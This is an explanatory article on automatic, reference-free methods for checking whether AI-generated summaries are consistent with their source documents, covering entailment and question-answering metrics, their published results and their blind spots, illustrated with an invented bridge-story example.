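# Checking the factual consistency of AI-generated text without reference answers: question-answering and atomic-fact methods, and where they fail

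## What factual consistency is and what checking it requires

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize a news article, answer a question from a manual or write a report from search results. Their output usually reads well, but some of it has no basis in the material the model worked from. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Readers can't identify them from the prose alone, so finding them requires comparing the output with the source document, the text it should be based on. Doing this by hand is slow, and since about 2019 researchers have built automatic metrics to do it. Most were first built for news summaries, which is why so many of the field's definitions and test sets come from journalism.

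Take a small invented case.

> **Source document:** The town council approved a new bridge in March. Work began in June. In August a flood damaged the site, and work was paused. Nobody was hurt.
>
> **Generated text:** The town council approved a new bridge in March. Work was paused in August after a flood injured a worker.

The generated text has the council, the bridge, the months and the pause right. The injured worker is an invention.

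### Consistency and correctness

A text is factually consistent if its source document supports every statement in it. Many papers call this faithfulness. Factual correctness instead requires every statement to be true of the world, whatever the source document contains. Suppose the flood did break a worker's arm and the reporter on the bridge story missed it. A summary repeating that nobody was hurt would then be consistent but incorrect, while the generated text above would be correct but inconsistent.

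In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) use the strict reading, counting a summary as consistent only if a reader could infer its contents from the document alone. Their example is a news item about a woman who fell from Peveril Point. A summary saying she fell from "a cliff" would be inconsistent because the article does not say that Peveril Point is a cliff, although it technically is one.

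In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued for a more lenient standard, under which a summarizer may add background knowledge, as a good sports reporter does, provided the additions are true. But they found that over 90% of the additions in machine-written summaries were false, so in 2020 the strict rule penalized very little that was true. That may have changed. Of the four systems they compared, the one pretrained on a large body of general text had the highest share of true additions (6.6%, against 2.2% for a system without pretraining), and later models train on far more text. The two standards call for different evidence, and annotators who confuse them produce labels that are hard to interpret.

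Consistency errors remained common in 2026. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models deliberately difficult questions, told them to cite sources for their factual claims, and then checked those sources. With web search on, the average hallucination rate was 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode. Wrong or nonexistent references explain little of this. On the research questions, 7.0% of the claims from Opus 4.5 had such a reference, while 29.5% had content that the cited source did not support; for GPT-5.2 the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. *HalluWorld* (May 2026), a benchmark with a different design, found error rates of 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for the better of two Claude Opus 4.6 configurations, on twelve test settings chosen because at least five models had error rates of 20% or more on them. Because both benchmarks are deliberately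 difficult, their results are good evidence that the errors persist, but not of how often someone summarizing an ordinary article would meet one.

### What "reference-free" means

The older way to grade generated text automatically is to compare it with a gold reference, an answer that a human wrote for the same task. Reference-free methods don't use a gold reference, but they still need a source document, or evidence that the checker retrieves from an encyclopedia or the web, to compare the text with.

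Checking without references is useful because most texts that anyone wants to check have no human-written model answer. Gold references are also often inconsistent with their sources. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read 500 BBC articles along with the one-sentence summaries written by the BBC's own journalists. The annotators found unsupported material in 76.9% of those summaries, about the same as in machine-generated summaries (73.1% to 79.3%). Each "summary" was the article's introductory sentence, which often held details that the rest of the article never repeated. Tam and colleagues, who needed consistent references for their own test, edited roughly 90% of those from the BBC and 30% of those from CNN and the Daily Mail.

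Maynez and colleagues also point out a drawback of doing without a gold reference. Anyone can game a pure consistency score by copying the first sentence of the source document, because the document always supports it. A high score means that a text added nothing unsupported, but it doesn't show whether the text is useful.

Counting shared words can miss factual inconsistencies. ROUGE, the most common score for summaries, measures how many words and word pairs a summary shares with the gold reference, and the length of the longest sequence of words they have in common. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two sentences about a vacation in Hawaii that are identical except that one contains the word "not". All six words of the shorter sentence recur in the longer one, as do four of its five word pairs, but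 the meanings are opposite. Measuring overlap with the source document instead would not help much. In the bridge story, seventeen of the generated text's twenty words also occur in the source.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected human judgments of 2,250 machine-written summaries and computed how well various metrics correlated with them. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together; Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. ROUGE's highest correlation over the whole collection was 0.14. The errors it detected were mostly invented material, which tends to introduce new words, and it was no help in detecting errors about who did what to whom.

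### Kinds of error

Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source document, while an extrinsic one adds something a reader could not infer from it. One of their example articles reports that the Conservatives had picked Zac Goldsmith as their candidate for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it. Another system renamed the candidate Nigel, which is extrinsic. One system also added the year 2016, which is extrinsic but correct, and the journalist's own summary included it too.

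Huang and colleagues instead use a logical definition, in which an intrinsic error contradicts or distorts the source document, and an extrinsic error is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on the injured worker. The source mentions no worker, so by origin the injury looks extrinsic. But it contradicts "Nobody was hurt", so it is intrinsic by the logical definition, which is more useful for a checker. If the source didn't include that sentence, the same injury would be extrinsic. Small differences in wording matter here. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a summary says an earthquake killed at least seven people and injured more than 100, where the source mentions "no immediate reports of injuries". They class this as extrinsic, which is reasonable because the absence of early reports does not rule out casualties.

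Pagnoni and colleagues built a finer typology, with seven types, for their dataset FRANK. The types are shown here with examples based on the bridge story.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The town council rejected a new bridge in March. |
| Entity | A main participant, or an attribute of one | The town council approved a new school in March. |
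| Circumstance | Time, place, manner and the like | Work began in July. |
| Coreference | A pronoun points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | A flood damaged the site in August. It had begun in June. |
| Discourse link | The order or causal tie between statements | Work stopped in August, and then a flood damaged the site. |
| Out of article | Information absent from the source | The bridge will cost nine million pounds. |
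| Grammatical | The sentence is too broken to mean anything | The bridge approved have paused. |

In the discourse link example, both halves are true and only their order is wrong. An annotator could call the injured worker example a predicate error ("injured" instead of "damaged"), an entity error (a worker instead of the site) or an out-of-article error, and FRANK's annotators could mark more than one.

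Only about 1% of the errors in FRANK fell outside the seven types. Entity and coreference errors were the most frequent in the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries, while out-of-article and entity errors were the most frequent in the one-sentence BBC summaries. The systems were old, and 60% of their summaries contained at least one error, so we can infer little about current models from the totals. On the longer summaries, the stronger systems made fewer errors within single statements, and coreference and discourse link errors made up a larger share of their remaining errors. This pattern may apply to current models better than the totals do.

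### Entailment and the simplest checker

One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "In August a flood damaged the site, and work was paused" entails "Work was paused in August" and contradicts "No flood reached the site in August". It is neutral towards a claim about the cost of the bridge, which it neither entails nor contradicts. Natural language inference (NLI) models are classifiers trained to sort pairs of texts into these three classes. They suit consistency checking because a consistent text is one that its source document entails. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, an NLI model's scores had a correlation of 0.431 with human verdicts on faithfulness, compared with 0.197 for the best version of ROUGE.

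However, early attempts to use off-the-shelf NLI models performed poorly. One reached 52% accuracy at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, where guessing gives 50%. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed the failure to text length, because NLI models are trained on pairs of single sentences and a news article can have fifty. Even in a short example from the paper, with four source sentences and three summary sentences, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the whole summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

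Their remedy is to split both texts into sentences and run the NLI model on every pair of source and summary sentences. Each summary sentence gets the highest entailment probability from any of its pairs, and the summary's score is the mean of these maxima. In the example, the maxima were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would have scored 0.985.

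The bridge story has four source sentences and two generated ones, which makes eight pairs. The first generated sentence is copied from the source and would score close to 1. No source sentence entails the second, about the injured worker. If its best score were 0.03, the text as a whole would score about 0.5, and the user would have to decide whether that is low enough to reject.

Researchers evaluate such a score against human labels, and a few statistics are common in these evaluations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent texts that a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent texts that it rejects. Plain accuracy can overstate how good a metric is when most texts are consistent. In one test set with 90.6% consistent summaries, a metric that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 90.6% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. AUC-ROC is the probability that a random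 consistent text scores higher than a random inconsistent one. It needs no cut-off, and guessing again gives 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the expected agreement. Two annotators who each accept 90% of texts at random will agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

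Across six labelled datasets, the method of Laban and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. A variant that replaced the maximum with a small trained layer, which uses all the scores for each summary sentence, reached 74.4%. An NLI model that received whole documents got 61.3%. The gain from splitting texts into smaller units depended heavily on the classifier, and seems to be largest when the classifier is weak. With an NLI model trained on one standard dataset, splitting both texts into sentences raised the original method's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on a second dataset, the original method scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

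Scoring whole sentences also causes problems. "Work began in June and was paused in August" is consistent with the bridge story, but no single source sentence entails it, so the method would give it a low score. The sentence about the injured worker is right about the pause, the month and the flood, but one low score for the whole sentence does not show which part is wrong.

### Four steps

Consistency metrics work in different ways, but all of them choose units to check, find evidence for each unit, judge the unit against the evidence, and combine the judgments into a score. SummaC uses an NLI model to check each sentence against the source sentence that supports it most strongly, then averages the results. The checker that Fan and colleagues built for questions on law, research and medicine uses a language model to extract single claims from an answer, then gathers evidence in up to five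 rounds of web search. Another model call compares each claim with roughly 1,500 words of the most relevant text, and the score is the share of claims that fail. Other methods turn the generated text into questions and compare the answers.

An error can go undetected at any of these points. If the choice of units drops the words "injured a worker", no later step can check them. If the search for evidence returns the sentence about the flood but misses "Nobody was hurt", the judge finds only a lack of support, not a contradiction. The judge may pass the claim anyway, because NLI models tend to rely on shared words, as Huang and colleagues note. Even if all these steps work, the overall score can hide the error. If nineteen of a text's twenty sentences are correct and one invents an injury, the mean is still about 0.95.

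## How question-answering metrics work

If a text is consistent with its source document, a question about the text should get the same answer from both. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the text, answer them from the source document and score how well the answers match those from the text. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers built these metrics from small models, each trained for one step. Large language models now do most of the work, but the order of the steps is much the same.

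### One sentence, step by step

The generated text begins "The town council approved a new bridge in March." To check this sentence, a program first picks out phrases that could serve as answers, usually noun phrases and named entities (names of people, places and organizations, and often dates). Here it would find "the town council", "a new bridge" and "March".

For each phrase, a question-generation model receives the sentence with the phrase marked and writes a question that the phrase answers. A question-answering model then tries to answer each question from the sentence alone, and the program discards any question the model can't answer. For example, it would discard "How much did the bridge cost?" if the sentence didn't mention the cost, because the question is faulty, not the sentence. The question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the source document.

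| Phrase in the sentence | Question | Answer from the source document | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town council | Who approved a new bridge in March? | The town council | 1 |
| a new bridge | What did the town council approve in March? | a new bridge | 1 |
| March | When did the town council approve a new bridge? | March | 1 |

The last column compares the two answers by token F1, which is twice the number of words they share divided by the total number of words in both. It is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with no word in common. The average here is 1, so the sentence passes.

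If the sentence said "a new school" instead, the second question would stay the same, and the answer from the source would still be "a new bridge". The two answers share two of their three words, so the wrong answer still gets an F1 of 0.67. The other two questions would now mention a school ("Who approved a new school in March?"). If the answering model overlooks this error, both still score 1, and the average is 0.89.

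### QAGS and FEQA

Two groups published this method in 2020. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, gave it a general formula and called their version QAGS. Let X be the source document and Y the summary. The question generator gives each possible question Q a probability p(Q | Y). The answering model gives each possible answer A a probability p(A | Q, X) when it reads the source document, and p(A | Q, Y) when it reads the summary. The consistency of the summary is the expected similarity of these two answer distributions:

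> consistency of Y = E[ D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) ) ], with Q drawn from p(Q | Y)

D can be any function that measures how similar two distributions are. Nobody can compute this exactly, since there are far too many possible questions, and a random sample would have to be large to give a stable estimate. QAGS therefore takes K questions that the generator considers highly probable, which Wang and colleagues admit may bias the result. It also replaces each answer distribution with its single most probable answer, and D with token F1:

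> QAGS score = (1/K) × Σ F1( aᵢ(X), aᵢ(Y) )

Here aᵢ(X) is the answer to question i from the source document, and aᵢ(Y) is the answer from the summary. In the experiments, the program took ten phrases from each summary and generated ten questions for each phrase. From these hundred questions, it removed duplicates, questions of one or two words, and questions the summary couldn't answer, then kept the twenty most probable.

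One of the paper's examples is an article about the knife attack near London Bridge, in which Usman Khan stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall. In the machine-written summary, a Faisal Khan entered a Cambridge University building. QAGS generated a question about where the attack took place, which scored 0 because the two answers shared no words. The attacker's name scored 0.5 because the surname was right. "Friday" against "Friday afternoon" scored 0.67. The average, including a fourth question about the weapons, is about 0.4.

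The other metric is FEQA (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020). It scores single sentences. Its question generator was trained on pairs of statements and questions, so when the year is masked in "Sally was born in 1958", it produces "When was Sally born?" FEQA answers the question only from the source document and compares that answer with the masked phrase. This avoids errors from also answering the question from the summary, but that extra step could reveal that a question makes no sense.

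To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues collected human judgments of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Three crowdworkers compared each sentence of a summary with the article, and the summary's score was the share of its sentences that a majority judged consistent with the article. The workers agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.51 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 for the BBC ones.

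On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.545 with these judgments, nearly twice that of the best word-overlap score (0.297). On the BBC summaries, its correlation was 0.175, compared with 0.132 for the best word-overlap score. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since the workers agreed less on these summaries and a one-sentence summary can only score 0 or 1.

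FEQA's correlations were 0.320 on CNN and Daily Mail sentences and 0.263 on BBC sentences. These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the two metrics, because Durmus and colleagues left out every sentence that was an exact copy of a source sentence or of part of one, and those are the easiest to get right. Their experiment does show that word overlap fails once a summarizer stops copying. On the BBC sentences, none of the overlap scores had a positive Pearson correlation with the human verdicts.

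Wang and colleagues also checked 400 questions about the BBC summaries by hand to see where the pipeline failed. Most of the questions were sound, but 8.75% were nonsense and another 3% had no answer in the summary. The answering model was wrong on 1.75% of the questions when it used the summary and on 32.5% when it used the article. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but F1 missed the match, as with "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" for where some mummified birds were found. Durmus and colleagues found similar problems in a sample of 100. Their answering model behaved correctly on 78% of the questions, and F1 penalized right answers that were worded differently. For example, "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" have an F1 of 0.4.

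Wang and colleagues tried three answering models and found that better ones did not improve the metric. The model with the best score on a standard question-answering test gave the lowest correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries (0.514), and the one with the worst score gave the highest (0.552). Perhaps wrong answers are about as common for good summaries as for bad ones, so they add noise without changing the order much. Asking more questions did raise the correlation, from 0.416 with five questions to 0.545 with twenty and 0.579 with fifty.

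### Questions from the source document

Both metrics take their questions from the summary, so neither measures how much of the source document it covers. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions from the source document for this purpose. Their metric has two halves. The first, precision, is close to FEQA's score:

> precision = the average of F1( answer from X, r ) over all pairs (q, r) generated from Y

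Each pair consists of a question q and the phrase r that answers it. QuestEval keeps a pair only if its answering model gets exactly r back from the text that the question came from, a stricter filter than that of QAGS, which asks only for some answer. The second half, recall, uses questions generated from the source document:

> recall = Σ W(q, X) × (1 − u(q, Y)) / Σ W(q, X)

In this formula, u(q, Y) is the probability, according to the answering model, that the summary doesn't answer q. The weight W(q, X) estimates how important the question is. It comes from a classifier trained on existing news summaries, where a question counted as important if the human-written summary answered it. QuestEval therefore needs reference summaries for training, but not to score a new text. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

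Recall measures whether the summary answers a question, not whether the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this because F1 scores "ACL" as zero when the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics". As a result, a summary that wrongly dates the council's approval to July would still count as answering when it happened.

Including recall makes the metric worse at checking consistency. Suppose the generated text were just the first bridge sentence, and it answered three of ten equally weighted questions from the source. Precision would be 1 and recall 0.3, for a combined score of 0.46, although every word is correct. On SummEval, a large set of news summaries rated by people, precision alone had a correlation of 0.465 with the consistency ratings, compared with 0.420 for the combined score and 0.305 for recall alone. Recall is more useful for judging whether a summary picked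 the important information, where the combined score had a correlation of 0.392 and precision alone only 0.222.

Computing the full score took 2.53 seconds per document on one consumer graphics card, or 1.82 seconds if the questions from the source were already stored. This is slower than counting shared words but faster than having a person read the document.

The same procedure also works with a human-written reference summary in place of the source document. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) presented QAEval, a metric that generates questions from the reference and answers them from the candidate summary. QAEval measures how much of the reference's content the candidate contains, so it isn't a consistency check, but its question generator and answering model were soon reused in a metric that is.

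### QAFactEval and the parts that mattered

By 2021, published comparisons disagreed about whether question-answering or entailment metrics were better, partly because each paper used its own data and baselines. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested several options for each component of the question-answering pipeline. They measured balanced accuracy on the validation part of the SummaC benchmark, the six labelled datasets that Laban and colleagues had collected. The best combination reached 77.5%, and they then changed one component of it at a time.

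| Change to the best combination | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5 |
| Named entities instead of noun phrases | 66.4 |
| Question generator with the freest wording | 67.0 |
| Smaller version of the answering model | 77.0 |
| Weakest of the other answering models | 75.7 |
| Token F1 instead of a learned comparison of answers | 71.7 |
| Exact match instead of a learned comparison | 68.4 |
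| Only checking whether the source answers the question | 73.3 |
| No question filtering | 73.8 |
| No answerability penalty | 72.1 |
| Neither filtering nor penalty | 67.4 |

The choice of phrases made the largest difference. A summary in these datasets had only about three named entities, while the other ways of choosing phrases found more than ten phrases. In the first bridge sentence, a named-entity tagger would probably find only "March", so no question would have the council or the bridge as its answer.

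The question generator that performed best wrote the clumsiest questions. They were about 17 words long and mostly copied from the summary, while the other generators' questions were about 10 words long. For example, one summary reported that the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The best generator wrote "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the answering model correctly found "Townsend's call-up". A more fluent generator wrote "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the model answered "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored 0.30. The extra words seem to have helped the answering model find the right passage.

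Swapping the answering model lowered performance by at most 1.8 points. But in all of these runs the same model, Electra-large, decided whether the source document could answer a question at all. The swaps changed only the wording of the answers to questions that had already passed this test, so the small drop doesn't show that any answering model is good enough.

That decision turned out to be important. Under the answerability penalty, a question scores 0 if the source document doesn't answer it, whatever phrase the answering model would have picked if forced to choose. But the metric catches the extrinsic error "The bridge will cost nine million pounds" even without the penalty. A model that has to answer "How much will the bridge cost?" from the source can't return "nine million pounds" because the phrase isn't there, so it returns something else and the answers don't match.

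The penalty is useful for intrinsic errors, which reuse material from the source document. Suppose the generated text reads "The town council paused work in August", but nothing in the source shows who paused the work. A model that must answer "Who paused work in August?" will probably pick "the town council", the only body in the story that could have done it. The answers then match, so the false sentence gets full marks without the penalty and 0 with it. This probably also explains why, in the table, checking only whether the source answers each question (73.3%) worked better than comparing the answers by token F1 (71.7%).

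The penalty can wrongly lower the score of a correct sentence. One article announced the last tour of the rock band Twisted Sister, and its summary correctly said "The band will perform two shows." The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the question scored 0. If forced to answer, the model would have returned "Twisted Sister", and the learned comparison would have scored that answer 0.80.

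On the benchmark's test set, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, against 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment metric, which compares sentence pairs as SummaC does. Fabbri and colleagues relabelled one of the six datasets, so these figures are not quite comparable with those of Laban and colleagues. The lead over entailment was small and uneven. The entailment metric led 89.8% to 84.1% on one dataset, and QAFactEval led 75.1% to 67.6% on another. The two kinds of metric made partly different mistakes, and a small model that used both scores reached 79.5% after training on labelled examples from each dataset. The model reached 78.3% when trained on artificial errors instead.

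The component results are now mostly of historical interest. The models had well under a billion parameters, and a current language model would have no trouble with a question about Paul Merson. But a metric can still only find errors in the phrases its questions cover, and it still has to detect when the source document contains no answer.

### Yes/no questions with an answer key

A large language model can write the questions and answer them, with a prompt for each task and no special training. It can also write yes/no questions, which are easier to score because there are no differently worded answers to compare. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for four yes/no questions about each summary, or three if the summary was very short.

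Their early prompts produced almost nothing but questions with the answer "Yes". They therefore told the model to write the correct answer after each question and to include at least one "No". The list of correct answers serves as an answer key. The model then answers the questions twice, once from the summary and once from the article, with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". The scores are simple fractions of the N questions:

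> consistency = (questions with the same answer from the summary and the source) / N
>
> hallucination = (questions with "Unknown" from the source but "Yes" or "No" from the summary) / N
>
> meta-evaluation = (questions whose answer from the summary matches the key) / N

For the first bridge sentence, the model might write "Did the town council approve a new bridge in March?" with the key "Yes", and "Did the town council reject the bridge?" with the key "No". Both texts give the same answers, so consistency is 1 and hallucination is 0. If the sentence had "school" instead of "bridge", the first question would become "Did the town council approve a new school in March?" The summary would give "Yes", but the source might give "No" or, since the council could have approved a school as well, "Unknown". Either answer lowers consistency, but only "Unknown" counts as a hallucination.

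The meta-evaluation score tests the question-answering system itself. The key and the answers both come from the summary, so a perfect system would always score 1. The averages for seven summarization methods were between 0.83 and 0.87. One of the seven, TextRank, only copies sentences from the article, so its consistency score should have been perfect, but it was 0.80, with a hallucination score of 0.10. The consistency scores of all seven methods were between 0.79 and 0.83. This spread is much smaller than the system's own error, and Gilhuly and Shahzad conclude that the system can't identify the best method. They report no correlation with human labels for it. A second version, in which the model listed the summary's facts and checked each one, did better on the same kind of self-check (0.87 to 0.93).

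The method needs three model calls per summary, one to write the questions and two to answer them. Gilhuly and Shahzad suggest that the answers might be more accurate if the model answered one question at a time, but it would then have to process the article again for every question, which takes a lot of computation with long documents.

In *Cross-Examination Framework*, Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026) made the key simpler still. Every question must have the answer "Yes" in the text it comes from. The model generates questions from both texts and answers each set from the other text, with "Yes", "No" or "IDK" (I don't know). There are three scores:

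> coverage = 100 − the percentage of source questions with the answer "IDK" from the generated text
>
> conformity = 100 − the percentage of source questions with the answer "No" from the generated text
>
> consistency = 100 − the percentage of generated-text questions with the answer "IDK" from the source

Only an answer of "IDK" lowers the consistency score, so the score can miss a contradiction. For the bridge story's second sentence, a natural question is "Did the flood injure a worker?" The source document contains "Nobody was hurt", so the answer is "No" and the score doesn't change. Conformity could reflect the contradiction, but only if one of the questions from the source is about injuries. Anyone using the framework to find false statements should therefore look at every mismatched answer, not just the consistency score.

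Raha and colleagues looked at mismatches when they compared the method with FRANK, a dataset of labelled errors from Pagnoni and colleagues. The questions detected 298 of 449 errors (66%) in CNN and Daily Mail summaries. This figure does not account for false alarms. They settled on ten questions per text. On English-Japanese translations by a small model, the variance of the consistency score fell from 145 with three questions to 15 with ten, and did not improve further with twenty.

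### LongSumEval

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to open questions, partly to ask "how" and "why" as well as "who" and "when". Like QuestEval, it checks in both directions, but it keeps the two scores separate. To measure consistency, a language model writes 4 to 10 question-answer pairs from the summary, then answers the questions from the source document or marks them as unanswerable. To measure coverage, it writes 6 to 12 questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary.

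> consistency = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ, where any sᵢ of 0.6 or less counts as 0
>
> coverage = (source questions that the summary can answer) / (all source questions)

N is the number of questions from the summary, and sᵢ is the similarity of the two answers to question i. Nguyen and colleagues tried three measures of similarity, and the most stable was ROUGE-1 F1, which is nearly the same as token F1. The cut-off of 0.6 removes partial credit for weak matches. "Usman Khan" against "Faisal Khan", at 0.5, now scores 0, but "Donald Trump" against his full title also scores 0, and "a new school" against "a new bridge", at 0.67, still passes. On SummEval, the exact cut-off had little effect on the overall results, with values from 0.2 to 0.7 giving correlations between 0.67 and 0.73.

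The comparison with human judgments used Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that the metric and the humans rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. The table shows the results for consistency, with a 32-billion-parameter language model and ROUGE-1 F1 for LongSumEval.

| Dataset | LongSumEval | QuestEval | QAEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
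| QAGS data, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.311 | 0.173 | −0.026 |
| QAGS data, BBC | 0.191 | 0.182 | −0.129 |
| Scientific papers | 0.455 | 0.273 | 0.030 |
| Government reports | 0.121 | −0.182 | 0.303 |
| Reddit posts | 0.252 | 0.245 | 0.046 |
| Patents | 0.800 | 0.000 | −0.200 |

LongSumEval outperforms QuestEval on every dataset, but only slightly on the BBC summaries and the Reddit posts. On the government reports, none of the metrics had a statistically significant correlation for consistency, which is disappointing for a method meant for long documents. The patent result looks very strong but wasn't significant either, which suggests that the correlation was calculated across the dataset's six summarization systems, not its 180 individual summaries. If the same is true of SummEval, its high figures show that the metric can rank systems by their average quality, which is easier than judging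 a single summary. The QAGS datasets have only one system each, so their lower figures must refer to single summaries and are a better guide for checking one text.

Using a smaller language model, with 8 billion parameters, lowered the correlation from 0.667 to 0.450 on SummEval and from 0.800 to zero on the patents. The same model writes the questions, answers them and decides which ones are unanswerable, so any of these steps could be responsible for the drop. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that the answering model matters little.

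A consistency check runs the language model twice, once over the summary and once over the source document, and then simple code compares the answers. The compute required therefore depends mostly on the length of the source. A coverage score requires two more passes.

Nguyen and colleagues also had three people review the questions and answers from the larger model. When the model gave an answer, it was factually consistent 99% of the time, and when it found none, it was right 87.5% of the time. The reviewers found that 98% of the questions were answerable from the document and 92% were about key information. But they judged that only 60% of the question sets covered all the key aspects that a summary should address. They judged coverage of the document rather than of the summary's claims, but the same prompt generates both kinds of question. An error that no question covers cannot lower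 the score, even if the answers are accurate.

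## Which errors question-answering metrics miss

Each question in a question-answering metric is about one phrase, so mismatched answers should show which words of a text are wrong. Some systems that correct summaries automatically rely on this. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that the metrics were poor at locating errors, even on datasets where they were good at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones.

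### Finding the wrong words

Kamoi and colleagues ran the test on two datasets of summaries in which people had marked the individual words that were wrong. CLIFF contains summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles written by the summarization models BART and PEGASUS. GD21 contains only BART's summaries of BBC articles. They counted a noun phrase or name as wrong if any word in it was marked wrong, then compared these labels with the scores that QAFactEval and QuestEval gave each phrase. They left out the questions QuestEval generates from the source document.

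They also ran two methods that don't use questions. Exact match marks a noun, adjective, number or pronoun as wrong if it doesn't appear in the source document. DAE is a trained entailment model that checks each grammatical link between two words of a summary, such as the link between a verb and its subject.

The table gives F1 scores for locating errors. F1 here combines the share of flagged phrases that are wrong with the share of wrong phrases that the method flags.

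| Method | GD21 (BBC) | CLIFF (CNN and Daily Mail) | CLIFF (BBC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Exact match has no model of meaning, yet it beat both question metrics on every dataset. The comparison favors the question metrics, because it includes only phrases that both of them scored. But the test sets are small. GD21's has 46 summaries with about 36 wrong phrases. The gap between exact match and QAFactEval was statistically significant on both parts of CLIFF but not on GD21.

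The ranking was different for verdicts on whole summaries. The question-answering metrics beat both other methods on GD21, roughly matched them on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and did worse on CLIFF's BBC summaries.

Exact match does well partly because invented names and numbers rarely occur in the source. In the generated text about the bridge, it would correctly flag only "worker". It would miss the error in "Work was paused in June" because "June" also appears in the source.

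### Words that no question asks about

Between 24.5% and 28.9% of the wrong words in the three test sets lay outside noun phrases and names, so neither metric scored them. About a quarter of these words were verbs, and slightly more were prepositions. Another 13% to 21% were punctuation marks, so the share of real errors missed is slightly smaller. The F1 scores above don't reflect these missed errors, because the location test covered only noun phrases and names.

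A wrong verb can still affect the score because it appears in the questions about the phrases around it. Suppose the generated text wrongly said "The town council rejected a new bridge in March." The question for "a new bridge" would be "What did the town council reject in March?" If the answering model found no answer in the source, the metric would mark "a new bridge" as wrong, although the error is in the verb. The metric would miss the error if the model answered "a new bridge" anyway.

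QAFactEval also discards about 30% of the noun phrases and names, because its answering model can't recover them from the summary. If it discards wrong phrases as often as right ones, its questions cover only about half of all wrong words. QuestEval discards fewer than 5%, because it asks several questions about each phrase and usually at least one is usable.

### Questions that repeat the error

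Kamoi and colleagues consider another problem more serious. The question generator works from the generated text, so it can copy an error from that text into a question about something else, which they call an inherited error. In one of their examples, a summary correctly says that someone collects matchbox labels but invents the detail that they have done so for 15 years. The question about the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article mentions nothing that anyone collected for 15 years, so the right response is that the question has no answer, and the metric then marks the correct detail, "matchbox labels", as wrong.

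The same thing happens with the second sentence of the bridge text, "Work was paused in August after a flood injured a worker." A generator that writes long questions, as QAFactEval's does, would produce something like this:

| Phrase | Question | Answer from the source document | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | What was paused in August after a flood injured a worker? | None | 0 |
| August | When was work paused after a flood injured a worker? | None | 0 |
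| a flood | What injured a worker before work was paused in August? | None | 0 |
| a worker | Who did a flood injure before work was paused in August? | None | 0 |

The three questions about the first sentence score 1 each, so the whole text scores 3/7, or 0.43. That is below most cut-offs, so the text would usually be rejected, as it should be. But six of the seven phrases are correct, and the metric marks three of those six as wrong.

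The inherited errors help the metric reach the right verdict on this text. If only "a worker" had scored 0, the text would have scored 6/7, or 0.86, and might have passed. Inherited errors occur only in texts that already contain an error, so they can't make a consistent text fail. A metric can therefore classify texts well even if it is bad at locating their errors.

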